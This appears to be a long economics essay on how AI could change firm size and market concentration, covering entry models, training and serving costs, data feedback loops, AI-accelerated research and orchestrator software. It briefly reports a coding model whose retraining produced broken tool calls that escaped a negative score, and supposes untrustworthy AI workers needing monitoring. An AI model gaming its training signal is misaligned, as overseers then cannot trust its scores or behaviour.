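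Dai replied with an arrangement that Hanson calls the "divisions" model. Each division works like a separate company, and the chief executive steps in only on the rare occasions when coordination would help, for example by making one division sell to another at cost. The firm then needs no enormous shared plan. Shah objected that the divisions would no longer succeed or fail separately, so the firm would lose the information that comes from watching some companies fail. Dai pointed out that each division can keep its own accounts and that the firm can close one that loses money. Shah answered that if a division is the only producer of something, the firm has nothing to replace it with and no rival to compare it with, though he wasn't sure that divisions would end up in that position.

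By the end, Shah had come to agree with Dai that conflicting aims hurt firms more than other coordination problems do. Dai remained a little uncertain, because Hanson had said that even people with perfectly matching values can coordinate badly, and Dai couldn't find where Hanson explained why. The argument is a weak basis for forecasting the size of firms, because it depends on how much of a large company's overhead comes from conflicting aims, and neither Shah nor Dai gave a measurement of that.

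It depends equally on AI workers reliably doing what their owner wants. An owner who can't trust them has to pay for monitoring again, and that cost may rise with the number of copies.

Shah also thought the argument might not apply to Drexler's services, because services optimised for different tasks may work at cross purposes, as employees do. Dai agreed, and saw this as another reason to expect competition to replace services with a unified AGI. Both wrote before foundation models became the usual base for services. If a scan reader and a billing checker are adapted copies of one model and follow the same owner's instructions, the owner may get most of the saving Dai described without building a unified agent. Building AI as separate services would then offer little protection against very large firms.

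### Cheaper dealing between firms

So far AI has lowered only the costs inside the firm. Coase's reasoning compares those costs with the cost of outside deals, which AI should lower too. Shahidi and colleagues observe that most of the cost of using markets is human labour that AI agents might do very cheaply. An agent can request many quotes at once, compare them, place the order and check that the goods arrive. Shahidi and colleagues expect significant shifts in what firms make and what they buy, but they don't say whether firms will get bigger or smaller.

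The earlier figures show why it could go either way. The firm began with 5,000 activities, when an outside deal cost $50 and the cost of handling an activity inside rose by 1 cent with each one added.

| What AI does to costs | Efficient number of activities |
|---|---|
| Inside costs rise 90% more slowly, outside deals still cost $50 | 50,000 |
| Both fall by 90% | 5,000 |
| Inside costs rise 90% more slowly, outside deals cost 99% less | 500 |

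Dai's argument describes the top row. That row could still be the right one, because AI removes the labour from dealings both inside and outside the firm but removes the conflict of interest only inside it. Two copies of the same AI that serve one owner can tell each other the truth. A buyer's agent and a seller's agent can haggle faster than people do, but each still has a reason to hide the worst price it would accept.

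Agents might also reduce the damage from conflict between firms. Shahidi and colleagues think agents could make it much cheaper to enforce commitments and verify identities, so that markets could use rules that had previously worked only in theory. Better contracts could help too. In the example of the medical model and the imaging product, the model's owner could supply the model at cost, 20 per hospital, in return for a fixed fee of between 800 and 1,200. The imaging firm would then charge hospitals 60, and both firms would do at least as well as before without merging. Firms already write contracts like this when they know enough about each other's business, and cheap, capable AI negotiators should make them more common.

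Dai's post opens with the possibility that AIs with different owners might coordinate easily by merging their goals into one. That would also give separate firms less reason to merge. But they might then act as a single firm while remaining legally separate, which would be worse for customers than the cheap contracts just described.

If both costs fall by 99%, the efficient firm still has 5,000 activities, but the total saving from doing them inside drops from $125,000 to $1,250. Coordination then has little effect on the firm's size, which depends on other things, such as who can afford to train the models. Shahidi and colleagues leave open whether successful sellers of AI agents will have to build their own foundation models. If they do have to, the agent business will probably become as concentrated as the foundation-model business already is, however cheap contracts become.

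### One giant or several

Even if Dai is right about efficient size, one firm or country won't necessarily dominate. One reply to the argument is that scale leads to extreme concentration only when combined with a large gap in capability. If many firms have equally good AI, they can all use it to grow, and none gains on the others. A lead in AI would be the main cause of concentration, and larger economies of scale would make that lead more valuable.

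That seems right about a single winner, though it is less reassuring about a handful of large firms. If five evenly matched firms each supplied everything, the hospital would have four alternatives to its current supplier. But if it got all its services from that supplier and the two fell out, it would have to replace every service at once.

Shah and Dai also disagreed about what would stop the growth. Shah relied on competition law, and worried more about governments that their citizens can no longer control. Dai understood American law to forbid mergers that may substantially lessen competition or tend to create a monopoly, and a merger between monopolies in separate industries might do neither. Shah guessed that the spirit of the law would cover such a case, but wanted to ask a lawyer.

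Dai thought that countries might relax their legal limits on the size of firms. On this view, the limits exist partly because overgrown firms waste resources, so countries would have less reason to keep them if AI removed the waste. Shah doubted that economic competition would put countries under much pressure to do this. An inefficient country usually survives, whereas an inefficient firm goes bankrupt, and a government answers to voters who may care about things other than efficiency. He accepted that military competition would create real pressure.

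Dai offered the Soviet Union as a precedent, since many people in the West favoured central planning when it looked as though the Soviet economy might outperform theirs. Dai admitted that the example is also a warning about predicting the future from theory. The theoretical case for central planning had also looked strong, but the Soviet economy did not outperform Western ones.

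## Training and serving costs, and how many providers they leave room for

Dai and Shah were arguing about overheads, the cost of running a very large firm. An AI provider also has to pay for the model itself, and most of that bill arrives before it has served anybody. The standard way to write this down is

average cost = F/q + c

where F is the cost of training, q is the quantity the firm serves over the model's life, and c is the cost of serving one more unit. Suppose a unit is a million tokens, F is $1 billion and c is $1. A firm that serves 1 billion units has an average cost of $2. At half that volume the average is $3. A firm that trained such a model for a single specialised service and sold only 10 million units would need $101 for each of them.

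If n firms each train a model and together serve a quantity Q, their total cost is nF + cQ, where F is the cost of training a model and c is the cost of serving one unit. One firm can therefore always supply the market at the lowest total cost, which makes it what economists call a natural monopoly. This is true however large the market is, so the term doesn't show how much a second firm would add to the total. If F is $1 billion and c is $1, a second firm raises the total cost of serving 1 billion units from $2 billion to $3 billion. At 100 billion units, it raises the total from $101 billion to $102 billion, about 1%, which is a small price for having a choice of supplier.

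A market can support several firms even when a single firm could supply it at the lowest total cost, because no one in the market is trying to minimise that total. A potential entrant considers only whether it would recover its own fixed cost, F, at the prices it expects after entering. A sole supplier usually charges well above average cost, which leaves room for another firm.

### How many firms fit

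The usual way to work out how much room there is goes back to Antoine Augustin Cournot, who published his model in 1838. Each firm decides how much to sell, taking the others' sales as given, and the price settles where customers buy it all. Suppose the keenest customer would pay $1 more than the serving cost for a unit, and that this margin falls in a straight line as firms sell more:

margin = 1 − X/S

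X is total sales. S measures the size of the market, as the quantity customers would take if the price only just covered serving.

A firm that sells x units earns x(1 − X/S) before paying for training. One more sale brings in the margin, but it also pushes the price down by 1/S on all the x units the firm already sells. The firm stops when the two effects balance, at 1 − X/S = x/S. With n identical firms, X = nx, so each sells S/(n + 1), the margin is 1/(n + 1), and each firm earns S/(n + 1)². Firms keep entering until those earnings only just cover F, which gives

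n + 1 = √(S/F)

If F is $1 billion and S is 16 billion units, S/F is 16 and three firms fit.

| Firms | Margin per unit | Each firm's earnings before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 cents | $4.00 billion | $3.00 billion |
| 2 | 33 cents | $1.78 billion | $0.78 billion |
| 3 | 25 cents | $1.00 billion | 0 |
| 4 | 20 cents | $0.64 billion | −$0.36 billion |

The three firms spend $3 billion on training when $1 billion would have been enough, and customers pay half the margin a monopolist would charge.

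If the market quadruples, S/F rises from 16 to 64 and the number of firms that fit rises from three to seven, a little more than double. If F also quadruples, S/F stays at 16 and only three firms fit.

Polo (2016), in *Entry Games and Free Entry Equilibria*, uses "natural monopoly" in a narrower sense, for a market where only one firm can cover its fixed costs. In the Cournot example, that happens only when S/F is below 9. Polo also shows that, across a wide range of economic models, tougher price competition leaves room for fewer firms. If AI models were perfectly interchangeable and providers competed by undercutting one another, two providers would be enough to push the price down to the serving cost. Neither would recover its training cost, and a third firm would stay out. More firms can survive if their models have different strengths or, less desirably, if they form a cartel.

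Economists often worry about too many firms entering a market. *Static Models of Oligopoly*, a set of lecture notes, shows that when S/F is 64, a planner who could control only the number of firms would choose three, while free entry produces seven. Each new firm takes much of its business from existing firms and pays for training again. But the calculation includes only prices and costs, so someone who also values a hospital's ability to leave a supplier might reasonably prefer seven.

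The theory of contestable markets, which Polo also covers, holds that the threat of entry alone can restrain a lone supplier's prices if entry is frictionless. The newcomer must have the same costs as the incumbent, customers must be ready to switch, and the newcomer must be able to serve them before the incumbent cuts its price, then leave and recover what remains of its investment. Foundation models seem to fall far short of the last condition. A developer that gives up can sell its chips, but the computing it used for training is gone, and few buyers want a model that lost to its competitors. Training also takes long enough for an incumbent to notice a rival before it enters the market.

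### When the entry fee grows with the market

So far F has been a fixed entry fee, like the price of the smallest workable factory. But in many industries, firms choose how much to spend. A soft-drink company decides how heavily to advertise, and a drug company decides how much research to do. When the market grows, winning a larger share is worth more, so every firm has a reason to spend more. The economist John Sutton called this kind of spending endogenous sunk costs. The costs are sunk because a firm can't get the money back, and endogenous because competition determines the amount. *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (Sutton 2007, first published in 1991) compares the theory with the history of twenty food and drink markets in six countries.

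Polo explains the idea with a small model by Richard Schmalensee. Every firm earns the same fixed margin m on each unit, and firms compete only through their spending, A. A firm's share of the customers is its own A^γ divided by the sum of A^γ over all firms. The exponent γ measures how strongly customers respond. If it is 1, a firm that outspends a rival two to one gets twice as many customers. If it is 1.25, the firm gets about 2.4 times as many. In equilibrium each firm spends

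A = γmS(n − 1)/n²

so spending rises in step with the size of the market. What remains to cover the fixed entry fee is

mS × [(1 − γ)/n + γ/n²]

When γ is 1 or less, the bracket is positive for any number of firms, so a big enough market can hold any number of them. When γ is above 1, the bracket reaches zero at n = γ/(γ − 1), regardless of S. For γ = 1.25, this happens at five firms, which would have nothing left to cover the entry fee, so at most four survive. Those four spend about 94% of their margins on competing with one another. If the market grows tenfold, there are still at most four firms, and each spends ten times as much.

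Schmalensee had advertising in mind, but the algebra is the same if A is spending on training. The film industry may be a closer precedent than soft drinks, because a film, like a model, costs a lot to make and little to supply to each additional customer. The economic historian Gerben Bakker describes how European companies at times supplied half the American market in the 1900s but had virtually disappeared from it by 1920. Spending on films escalated while the American market was growing fast, and eight companies came to dominate international production and distribution. The European firms were profitable overall but couldn't take part in the escalation, and they couldn't catch up after the First World War. The war presumably also hurt European film-makers for reasons unrelated to Sutton's theory, which makes the case less clear as evidence for it.

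In a second book, Sutton extended the argument to research and development, where the outcome depends on how much a firm can benefit from its research spending. He summarises this in a parameter called alpha. *Technological concentrations*, a review of the book in Times Higher Education, admires it but finds problems in matching neat theories to messy evidence.

The number of AI providers the market has room for depends on how many customers leave when a rival's model is better. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital*, assume that buyers care about a model's capability relative to its rivals. If a leader stops investing, its model then gradually loses value even though it works as well as before. They call this the Red Queen effect. Their theory and simulations show what follows if buyers behave this way, but can't show that they do.

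Many buyers probably wouldn't switch providers to get a better model for routine work. A hospital whose software already codes nearly every invoice correctly gains little from a more capable model, though it might switch at once for one that catches more rare tumours. Sutton's limit on the number of suppliers could therefore hold for the most demanding work, while routine work supports many suppliers.

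### The cost argument for foundation models

Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, gave the first full statement of the cost argument for this industry. They divide a provider's costs into a large fixed cost of training, which covers computing, data and scarce researchers, a much smaller cost for each version fine-tunes for a particular customer, and a low cost of answering each request. They conclude that the market for the most capable models tends towards natural monopoly and will probably have one or a few suppliers. They expect intense competition in less capable models, because older models need less computing and more engineers know how to build them.

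They don't think the savings from having a single producer justify a monopoly, because that producer would have a lot of market power.

Vipra and Korinek's argument has a gap. In the entry formula, high training costs limit the number of firms only relative to the size of the market, which they think might eventually include the whole economy. If training costs stayed fixed while the market grew that much, there would be room for dozens of providers. For the market to stay concentrated, training costs have to grow as fast as the market does.

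Vipra and Korinek do give reasons to expect that. Better models need proportionally more computing, and when their paper was written, researchers estimated that the computing for large training runs was doubling about every ten months. Vipra and Korinek also argue that a leader keeps its early advantage only by spending heavily on products, marketing and distribution. These expenses are what Sutton calls endogenous sunk costs, though the paper doesn't use his term.

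By contrast, they thought network effects, where a product improves because more people use it, were relatively minor in 2023. Their case for concentration is based mostly on the cost of supplying models.

### What training costs now

Firm cost figures are scarce, partly because developers publish little about their models. Vipra and Korinek cite an estimate of more than $100 million for GPT-4, OpenAI's market-leading model when they wrote, and a reported $1.2 billion for the supercomputer that Microsoft built to train and run OpenAI's models. They warn that many estimates cover only the final training run and omit the trial runs before it.

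*A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs* (Hao and Merrill, 2026) uses growth rates that the research organisation Epoch AI was publishing in May 2026. The computing used for frontier training was growing fivefold a year, and the computing that a dollar buys was growing 1.37-fold, so the cost of computing for a frontier run was growing about 3.65-fold a year. Three years at that rate would turn $100 million into roughly $4.9 billion. This extrapolates from an uncertain starting point, and no company's accounts confirm it, but it suggests that the cost of entry at the frontier is now in the billions.

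Suppose S/F is 64, which leaves room for seven firms, and each year the market doubles while training costs grow 3.65-fold. After one year, S/F is about 35 and there is room for four firms. After two years, it is about 19 and there is room for three. The number of firms would hold steady if the market also grew 3.65-fold a year.

Neither rate can last. Vipra and Korinek mention a projection in which, by 2036, the computing for a single model would cost more than the American economy produces, so growth in that cost has to slow well before then. If the market is still growing when that happens, it should have room for more firms.

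Capital spending is much larger than the cost of any one model. Zhang and Zhang write that a year's spending on infrastructure for training and running AI is now comparable to the GDP of a mid-sized economy, and they cite a projection of $400 billion for the world market in AI servers in 2025. These sums can't be used directly as F in the formula, because data centres also serve customers and their owners can rent spare capacity to other firms, including rivals. A company that abandons its model also keeps the data centre it built.

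### How much a sole supplier would spend

Hao and Merrill ask how large a training run would pay for itself. In their model, a firm chooses the number of parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), the amount of training data and the number of tokens to sell. More parameters and data improve the model, and each customer buys only if the quality meets its own minimum. Raising quality therefore brings in more customers but makes training more expensive, and a larger model also costs more to run per token.

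How much training is profitable depends on how quickly the gains from quality tail off. In what one paper calls a reasonable default case, the most profitable training budget can grow by at most about 4.11-fold a year. The paper compares this with the fivefold growth in computing and concludes that the industry is spending more than is profitable.

That comparison seems to mix two units, because their limit of 4.11 applies to dollars and the fivefold figure applies to computation. In dollars, the growth is about 3.65-fold, within the limit. Their warning looks stronger if hardware stops improving, because fivefold growth in computation would then mean fivefold growth in dollars, above even their highest limit of 4.66. It is also stronger if developers run short of data, because better hardware should then reduce the best training budget.

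Hao and Merrill state as a key assumption that the firm has a monopoly. Their model therefore can't be used to predict how many firms will survive, and it may be a poor guide to what several of them would spend. A monopolist improves its AI model only to attract new customers or charge existing ones more, while a firm with rivals also does so to take their customers, which is why Sutton expects spending to escalate. But a firm with a quarter of the market has fewer sales over which to spread the cost.

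### Serving customers at scale

Hao and Merrill's cost formulas also show when training becomes a small part of the average cost. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6ND arithmetic operations, and producing T tokens for customers takes about 2NT. The ratio of training to serving compute is therefore 3D/T. For a model trained on 10 trillion tokens, the two are equal once customers have used 30 trillion tokens. By 300 trillion, training is about 9% of the total. Past that point, a rival with ten times the sales has only a small advantage in computing costs, though staff, data and failed experiments would add to the fixed costs.

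These formulas treat every token served as equally costly. In practice a larger provider can serve more cheaply in at least two ways.

The first is batching. To produce each token, a chip has to read the model's parameters from memory, which often takes longer than the arithmetic. If it works on many requests at once, it reads the parameters only once for all of them. Suppose a server costs $20 an hour, each reading takes 20 milliseconds, and each request adds half a millisecond. Working on one request at a time, the server produces a million tokens for $114. With 40 requests together the cost is $5.56, and with 400 it is $3.06. But in a batch of 400, every customer waits 220 milliseconds for each token, and this delay limits how large the provider can make its batches.

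The other saving comes from utilisation, the share of the time that servers are busy. A server costs nearly the same busy or idle, and a provider needs spare servers for busy moments. If requests arrive independently and an average of N are running at once, the number fluctuates by about √N. A cautious provider might keep capacity for N + 3√N. Its servers would then be busy 63% of the time with an average of 25 requests running, 94% with 2,500, and 97% with 10,000. Real requests aren't independent, since offices open at the same hour, so it also helps to have customers in several time zones or work that can wait until night.

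Both savings are large for a firm that is just starting but small for one that already has plenty of traffic. On these illustrative but plausible numbers, serving costs would make it hard for a hospital to run a large model by itself, but would give the largest provider little advantage over the third-largest. The pressure towards very few providers comes mainly from training costs.

### What a firm avoids by renting

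A firm that sells one service can avoid nearly all of this cost by renting a model. In the market with three providers, rent is $1.25 per unit, which covers the $1 serving cost and the 25-cent margin. If the firm spends $1 million adapting the model and sells 10 million units, its average cost is 10 cents for adaptation plus $1.25 in rent, or $1.35. If it trained its own model instead, its average cost would be $101, as in the first example. Training its own would become cheaper only if it sold about 4 billion units, as many as each of the three providers sells.

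A firm that rents a model doesn't have to pay for research staff, training data or trial runs, or risk having idle servers. It still has to adapt the model, test it and supply data about the task. Vipra and Korinek point out that the firm often already has this data, such as a healthcare company's treatment records, while a model developer would have to buy it to sell the same service.

The firm still pays for training through the 25 cents, but it doesn't have to find the billion dollars in advance, so more firms can exist. With an entry fee of $1 million, a service whose customers would buy 400 million units at cost has room for nineteen vendors, though all nineteen could be renting from the same three providers.

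In exchange, the firm loses control over its largest cost. A provider can raise its price up to the point where leaving becomes worthwhile for the firm. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examines how a provider might influence that point. In the paper's economic model, a developer sets a fee and decides how open to be, meaning how much documentation, how many tools and what rights to give firms that adapt its AI model. One such firm builds a service on the AI model. In the next period, a second developer offers a competing one, and the firm can switch.

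Openness makes a developer's model cheaper for a firm to adapt, but the published tools make it easier for the firm to adapt a rival's model later. The firm also gains experience that applies only to the model it already uses. If that experience is worth little, the developer does best to open up fully, charge a high fee and accept that the firm will switch. If it is worth somewhat more, the developer keeps the fee high but is less open, so that switching stays expensive. If it is very valuable, the developer lowers its fee and becomes more open again, because a firm that uses the model heavily will have learned too much about it to switch.

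The first developer is trying to keep its customer. Describing this as deterring entry, as some do, overstates it a little, because in the main version of the economic model the rival enters whatever the first developer does. Still, the formula for the number of firms assumes that a newcomer can compete for every customer on equal terms. If many customers are tied to another developer's AI model, the newcomer's S is smaller than the market's, and fewer developers will find entry worthwhile.

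Forcing the developer to be fully open doesn't necessarily help. Xu and colleagues find that it can make the rival so attractive that the developer stops trying to keep the firm as a customer and returns to charging a high fee. The firm then adapts the model less in the first period, and the resulting loss can outweigh the later gain from easier switching. This problem can disappear if the firm's experience carries over to the rival's model.

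The developer and the firm could also merge, which removes the fee between them but commits the service to one model. In Xu and colleagues' analysis, customers gain from the merger when experience with a particular model is valuable enough. Otherwise they can lose, because the merged company doesn't use a rival model that would have been cheaper to adapt.

A provider can also cut a renter off, and Vipra and Korinek note that it has a motive to do so once it sells competing services. It can also discriminate in milder ways. Before releasing GPT-4, OpenAI gave a few partners early access, so they could start building before their competitors. One of them was the payments company Stripe, in which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had invested. A renter that loses access can switch to an open-weight model if one is good enough for the task. If none is, and all three providers refuse to serve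 it, the firm with costs of $1.35 a unit will see them rise back to $101.

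## Learning from use and automated research as sources of a lasting lead

A newcomer that can pay for training may still lack a rival's years of records of how customers used its service, or an AI system like the one that helps the rival's researchers build the next one. Both advantages can compound. Use produces data, which improves the service and attracts more use. Better AI speeds up AI research, which produces better AI. If either loop is strong enough, a provider that is six months ahead today might stay ahead permanently.

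### What pooled experience is worth

Drexler writes that combining information from many deployed systems can give "decisive advantages to centralized development". In his example, a self-driving car that learned only from its own trips couldn't compete with cars whose maker trains one driving system on data from all their trips. With N cars, the maker gathers experience N times as fast and spreads the cost of training over N cars. If the maker corrects each new error promptly, a particular car has at most a 1/N chance of encountering it.

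This is a good argument for pooling the experience of one firm's cars, but it doesn't establish how much of an advantage a large fleet has over a smaller one. Suppose a dangerous situation arises once in a million trips. A firm whose cars make 100,000 trips a day encounters it about every ten days, and a rival half that size about every twenty, so both soon learn to handle it. If the situation arises once in a billion trips, the firms encounter it about every 27 and 55 years. If there are thousands of different situations that rare, the larger firm will have seen about twice as many of them.

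Two economists, Hagiu and Wright (2020), in *Data-enabled learning, network effects and competitive advantage*, worked out when a rival can overcome a head start in data. In their model, an incumbent and an entrant compete for the same customers in every period, here a year. A firm's product is worth s + f(N) to each customer. The first part, s, is what it would be worth without any customer data, and f(N) is what the firm has added by learning from N past years of sales. Both firms look ahead, so either may sell below cost now to get data that will pay later. The entrant wins if s + L is at least as high for it as for the incumbent, where

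L = (1 − δ) × [f(N) + δf(N + 1) + δ²f(N + 2) + …]

and δ, between 0 and 1, is the weight a firm gives next year's money relative to this year's. L is a weighted average of what learning would add in each future year if the firm served all the customers from now on.

If the firms learn equally well and their products are otherwise equal, the one with more data wins, learns more, and wins more easily the year after. But an entrant that learns better can win even if it starts with no data. Suppose δ is 0.9 and the incumbent has learned all it can. Its learning adds 10 every year, so its L is 10. The entrant's learning adds nothing in the first year, then rises by 4 a year until it adds 16. Its L is about 12.4, so it wins. If its learning stopped at 12, its L would be about 9.8 and it would lose, even though it would have had the better product from the fourth year on.

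The entrant's product is worth 10 less than the incumbent's in the first year, 6 less in the second and 2 less in the third, so to win it has to undercut the incumbent by those amounts. Hagiu and Wright assume that it can afford to, and that neither firm has fixed costs. An entrant that also has to train new foundation models could run out of money before its data made it profitable.

A technique that lets firms learn from less data can help either the leader or the firm that is behind. If neither firm has enough data to improve its product yet, the technique helps the leader, because the leader's advantage takes effect sooner. If both are already improving, it helps the firm that is behind, because the leader soon runs out of things to learn.

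It also matters whose service the data improves. When a thermostat learns what time one household gets up, the neighbours' thermostats don't improve. Hagiu and Wright call this within-user learning. It makes customers reluctant to leave but doesn't help the firm win new ones. With across-user learning, each customer's data improves the product for everybody. An imaging service might do both, adjusting to one hospital's scanners and learning to recognise rare tumours from all its hospitals' scans. A hospital then wants the service it expects other hospitals to choose, because that one will improve most and switching later will be difficult. An incumbent that everybody expects to win can therefore keep winning even if its product is worse.

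Hagiu and Wright (2021) explain in *Is knowledge power?*, an article for a business audience, why many data advantages fade. Google's Nest was the first smart thermostat, but it now has strong competitors because a thermostat quickly learns what a household likes. Rivals can also copy visible improvements or buy similar data. The advantage lasts longer where rare cases matter. A driver-assistance system may reach 90% accuracy with a moderate amount of driving but need far more to reach 99.99%, and drivers' lives depend on the difference.

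### Measured returns to usage data

Some of the most careful measurements of how much user data helps come from web search. Klein, Kurmangaliyeva and colleagues (2025), in *How Important Are User-Generated Data for Search Result Quality?*, had Cliqz, a small German search engine, run the same algorithm on different amounts of user data. More data greatly improved the results for rare queries, which made up 74% of the traffic. It did almost nothing for popular queries, where Cliqz was already about as good as Google.

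Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026), in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, found smaller returns to data for Bing, a larger engine. From Microsoft's internal records, they estimate that access to Google's data would raise Bing's click-through rate, a standard measure of how relevant results are, from 23.5% to 24.8%. They call this part of their work more speculative than the rest. The two findings are compatible if returns are logarithmic, as they appeared to be for Bing, so that each tenfold increase in data brings the same improvement. Cliqz was smaller, so it had more tenfold increases still to come.

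Allcott and colleagues also found that Google keeps many users because they have never tried Bing. They offered Google users $10 to use Bing for two weeks, and 58% switched. A third of those who switched chose to stay with Bing afterwards, and most of them said it was better than they had expected. A leader can evidently keep such customers even if its extra data adds little to quality.

Search may be a poor guide to AI systems that do longer and more varied work. Cursor, a company that sells an AI coding assistant, retrains its model on what customers do with it. In each round, its software converts billions of tokens of user interactions into scores for the model's behaviour. Cursor then adjusts the model, tests it, and releases it if the results are good. According to a summary on daily.dev, a site for programmers, a new version comes out every five hours. For Composer 1.5, users kept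 2.28% more of the model's edits and sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups. The training also produced bad habits, such as making broken tool calls, which escaped a negative score. The figures are Cursor's own. Gains of 2% or 3% don't look like a runaway lead, but they could add up if Cursor can keep repeating them.

A firm doesn't need to train a foundation model from scratch to run this loop. Chowdhry (2026), in *Cursor*, reports that the later Composer 2.5 starts from the same open-source checkpoint (saved model) as Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Composer 2.5 scored 63.2% on Cursor's benchmark, against 64.8% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and 64.3% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*. Cursor wrote the test and also improved the model in other ways, so the score doesn't show how much the usage data contributed.

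Li, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Revision-Based Learning from Interactive Experience and Feedback*, compared sources of feedback more directly by training two code-writing models on criticisms of generated websites. Some criticisms came from inspecting the code or from automated tests, and others from what users said or from recordings of them using the sites. The recordings produced the largest gains in usability overall, though the effect varied with the model, and there were only 355 of them, from 24 people. If this holds for commercial products, usage data is valuable, but a newcomer could collect enough to get started.

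### Who gets the data

The Mercatus Center's *Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry?* argues that data is not a worry because developers can get training data from open sources or buy it. But this applies mostly to data that already exists. Radsch (2026), in *Layered Data Layered Power*, argues that market power increasingly comes from controlling how future data is created and who can use it.

Radsch's point matters more if data ages quickly. Suppose usage data loses half its value each year. A firm of any age then holds at most the equivalent of two years of fresh data. A newcomer with as many users as a long-established incumbent would have half as much data by value after one year and 88% as much after three. Old records would give the incumbent little protection, but the newcomer would still need to attract as many users. In Zhang and Zhang's theory, competition between similar providers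 is stable if data loses its value fast enough relative to how well firms learn from it. If data loses its value more slowly than that, a small lead grows until one firm takes the market.

A firm that owns several services may also be able to use the data from one to improve another, as Hovenkamp points out in an article on AI and antitrust law. A single vendor could use a hospital's triage records to improve its scheduling service, whereas separate vendors would first have to agree to share them. The orchestrator's owner may see requests to every service, whoever owns it. But data from one service doesn't always help another. The founder of x.ai, a company whose software arranged meetings by email, said that Google's huge stock of emails and calendars contained no examples of people negotiating with a software agent, which he needed.

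Contracts can limit how much a provider learns from its customers' use. If a hospital forbids its vendor to train on its data, the vendor can still serve the hospital but learns nothing from it that would help with other customers. If most large customers insist on such a clause, the provider with the most customers may not have the most usable data.

Copying also weakens the loop, because a rival that trains its own model to imitate the leader's answers gets some of what the leader learned from users without having those users. A clause that forbids this protects the leader if the leader can detect the copying and enforce the clause.

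Forcing the leader to share its data can weaken price competition before the data is shared. In Hagiu and Wright's model, an entrant that expects to receive the data soon has less reason to win customers with low prices now, so the incumbent can charge more in the meantime. Customers can be worse off overall if the entrant's product is good enough to have competed hard without the data.

### When AI speeds up AI research

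If AI research tools help to build better ones, as Drexler expects, what matters for competition is who can use them. Suppose first that two firms each use only their own. Let A be a firm's AI capability, and suppose it grows at the yearly rate

growth rate of A = r × A^b

where r is the rate when A is 1, and b determines whether growth speeds up as the AI improves. More capable AI gets research done faster, but researchers tend to find the easy improvements first, so each doubling of capability may take more work than the one before. If a doubling makes research 40% faster and the next doubling takes 20% more work, it takes 1.2/1.4, or 86%, as long. Growth is speeding up, and b is positive. If the next doubling takes 60% more work, it takes 114% as long, and b is negative.

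Suppose r is 0.5, the leader starts at 1 and the follower starts at 0.8. The table shows where they are after 18 months.

| b | Leader | Follower | Leader ÷ follower | Follower's lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 6.0 months |
| 0 | 2.12 | 1.69 | 1.25 | 5.4 months |
| −1 | 1.75 | 1.55 | 1.13 | 4.8 months |

The leader began 1.25 times as capable as the follower. That ratio grows when b is positive, stays constant when b is zero and shrinks when b is negative. But in each row the lag in months stays the same, because the follower later passes through the same levels at the same speed. A six-month lag matters much more if capability is changing quickly. With b at 1, the leader is six times as capable as the follower after about 23 months. The formula gives the leader infinite capability at two years, so the formula must stop being accurate before then.

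The lag itself grows if the follower has less computing power and so a lower r. If b is zero, a follower that grows at 45% a year while the leader grows at 50% falls about 1.3 months further behind each year. The two loops can reinforce each other, because a provider with more users has more revenue to spend on computing.

It is hard to measure b from how much research work AI does. Suppose writing code takes 30% of a project's time and AI does 80% of the coding instantly. The project still takes 76% as long, making it only about 1.3 times as fast, because researchers have to decide what to try and wait for experiments to run. A rapid release schedule like Cursor's isn't enough evidence either, since one version may do nothing to speed up work on the next. Stronger evidence would be each doubling of capability taking less time than the last, without more staff or computing.

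Followers can also learn from the leader, by reading its papers, hiring its staff or studying its products. Suppose b is 1, and this adds s × (A_L/A_F − 1) to the follower's growth rate, where A_L is the leader's capability and A_F is the follower's. The ratio A_L/A_F then grows at the rate

(A_L/A_F − 1) × (rA_F − s)

Here rA_F is the follower's growth from its own research. The gap narrows while s is larger than rA_F, stays the same when the two are equal, and widens when s is smaller. If s is 0.6, the follower in the example gains on the leader at first, because its own research gives it growth of only 0.4. Once the follower's capability passes 1.2, the gap widens again. To prevent this, copying would have to speed up along with research. AI may well help followers copy faster, but a leader can slow them down by publishing less and restricting access to its models.

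The leader could also rent out its research tools. If the follower's growth then depended on the leader's AI instead of its own, both would grow at the same rate and the ratio would stay at 1.25, whatever the value of b. If b is positive, the follower would do better than it would with its own tools, until the leader withdrew them.

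## Control of the software that assigns work to services

The company that runs an orchestrator, the software that assigns jobs to services, can influence who earns money from AI without owning any of the services. A provider that rents out its model doesn't usually control which service gets a particular job. *AI Compute Architecture and Evolution Trends* (Liang, 2025) compares orchestrators to operating systems for agents. Besides assigning tasks, orchestrators check results, keep performance records and enforce policies.

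### One request, step by step

Suppose a hospital manager types "Get last week's 300 chest scans reported by Friday, for no more than $3,000" into an orchestrator that belongs to an outside company.

The orchestrator has to interpret the manager's request, because "reported" could mean that software has drafted a report or that a radiologist has signed one. It may ask the manager, or it may assume that a draft is enough. If it assumes so, vendors that charge more because they employ radiologists lose the job before anyone compares prices.

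The orchestrator then determines how to divide the work. It could buy complete reports from one vendor, or buy readings of the scans from one and have another turn them into prose. Buying the readings separately lets a firm that only reads scans compete for that part of the job. It also lets the orchestrator's owner keep the writing for its own model.

The orchestrator searches a directory of services, drops most of the entries and ranks the rest. The orchestrator's owner chooses the directory, sets how much price, speed and past accuracy count, and decides whether vendors can pay for a higher rank.

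The orchestrator determines how many services to request quotes from, which to contact first, how long to wait and how much information to send. A service that receives only the images will probably do worse than one that also receives the patients' histories.

Checking the results requires deciding what is good enough. The orchestrator might compare a sample of the readings with those of a second service, or accept anything in the right format. A vendor that fails the check may lose the payment and rank lower next time.

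The software's owner can charge the hospital, take a commission from the vendor, or both. If the owner also sends the invoice, the hospital may never learn which vendor read the scans.

The vendor sees very little of how the orchestrator assigns work, so if requests stop arriving, it can't tell whether a rival was cheaper, the directory changed, or the orchestrator started doing the work itself. Testing the orchestrator once wouldn't be enough to find out, because the same request can lead to different choices on different runs.

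### How an orchestrator can take a vendor's business

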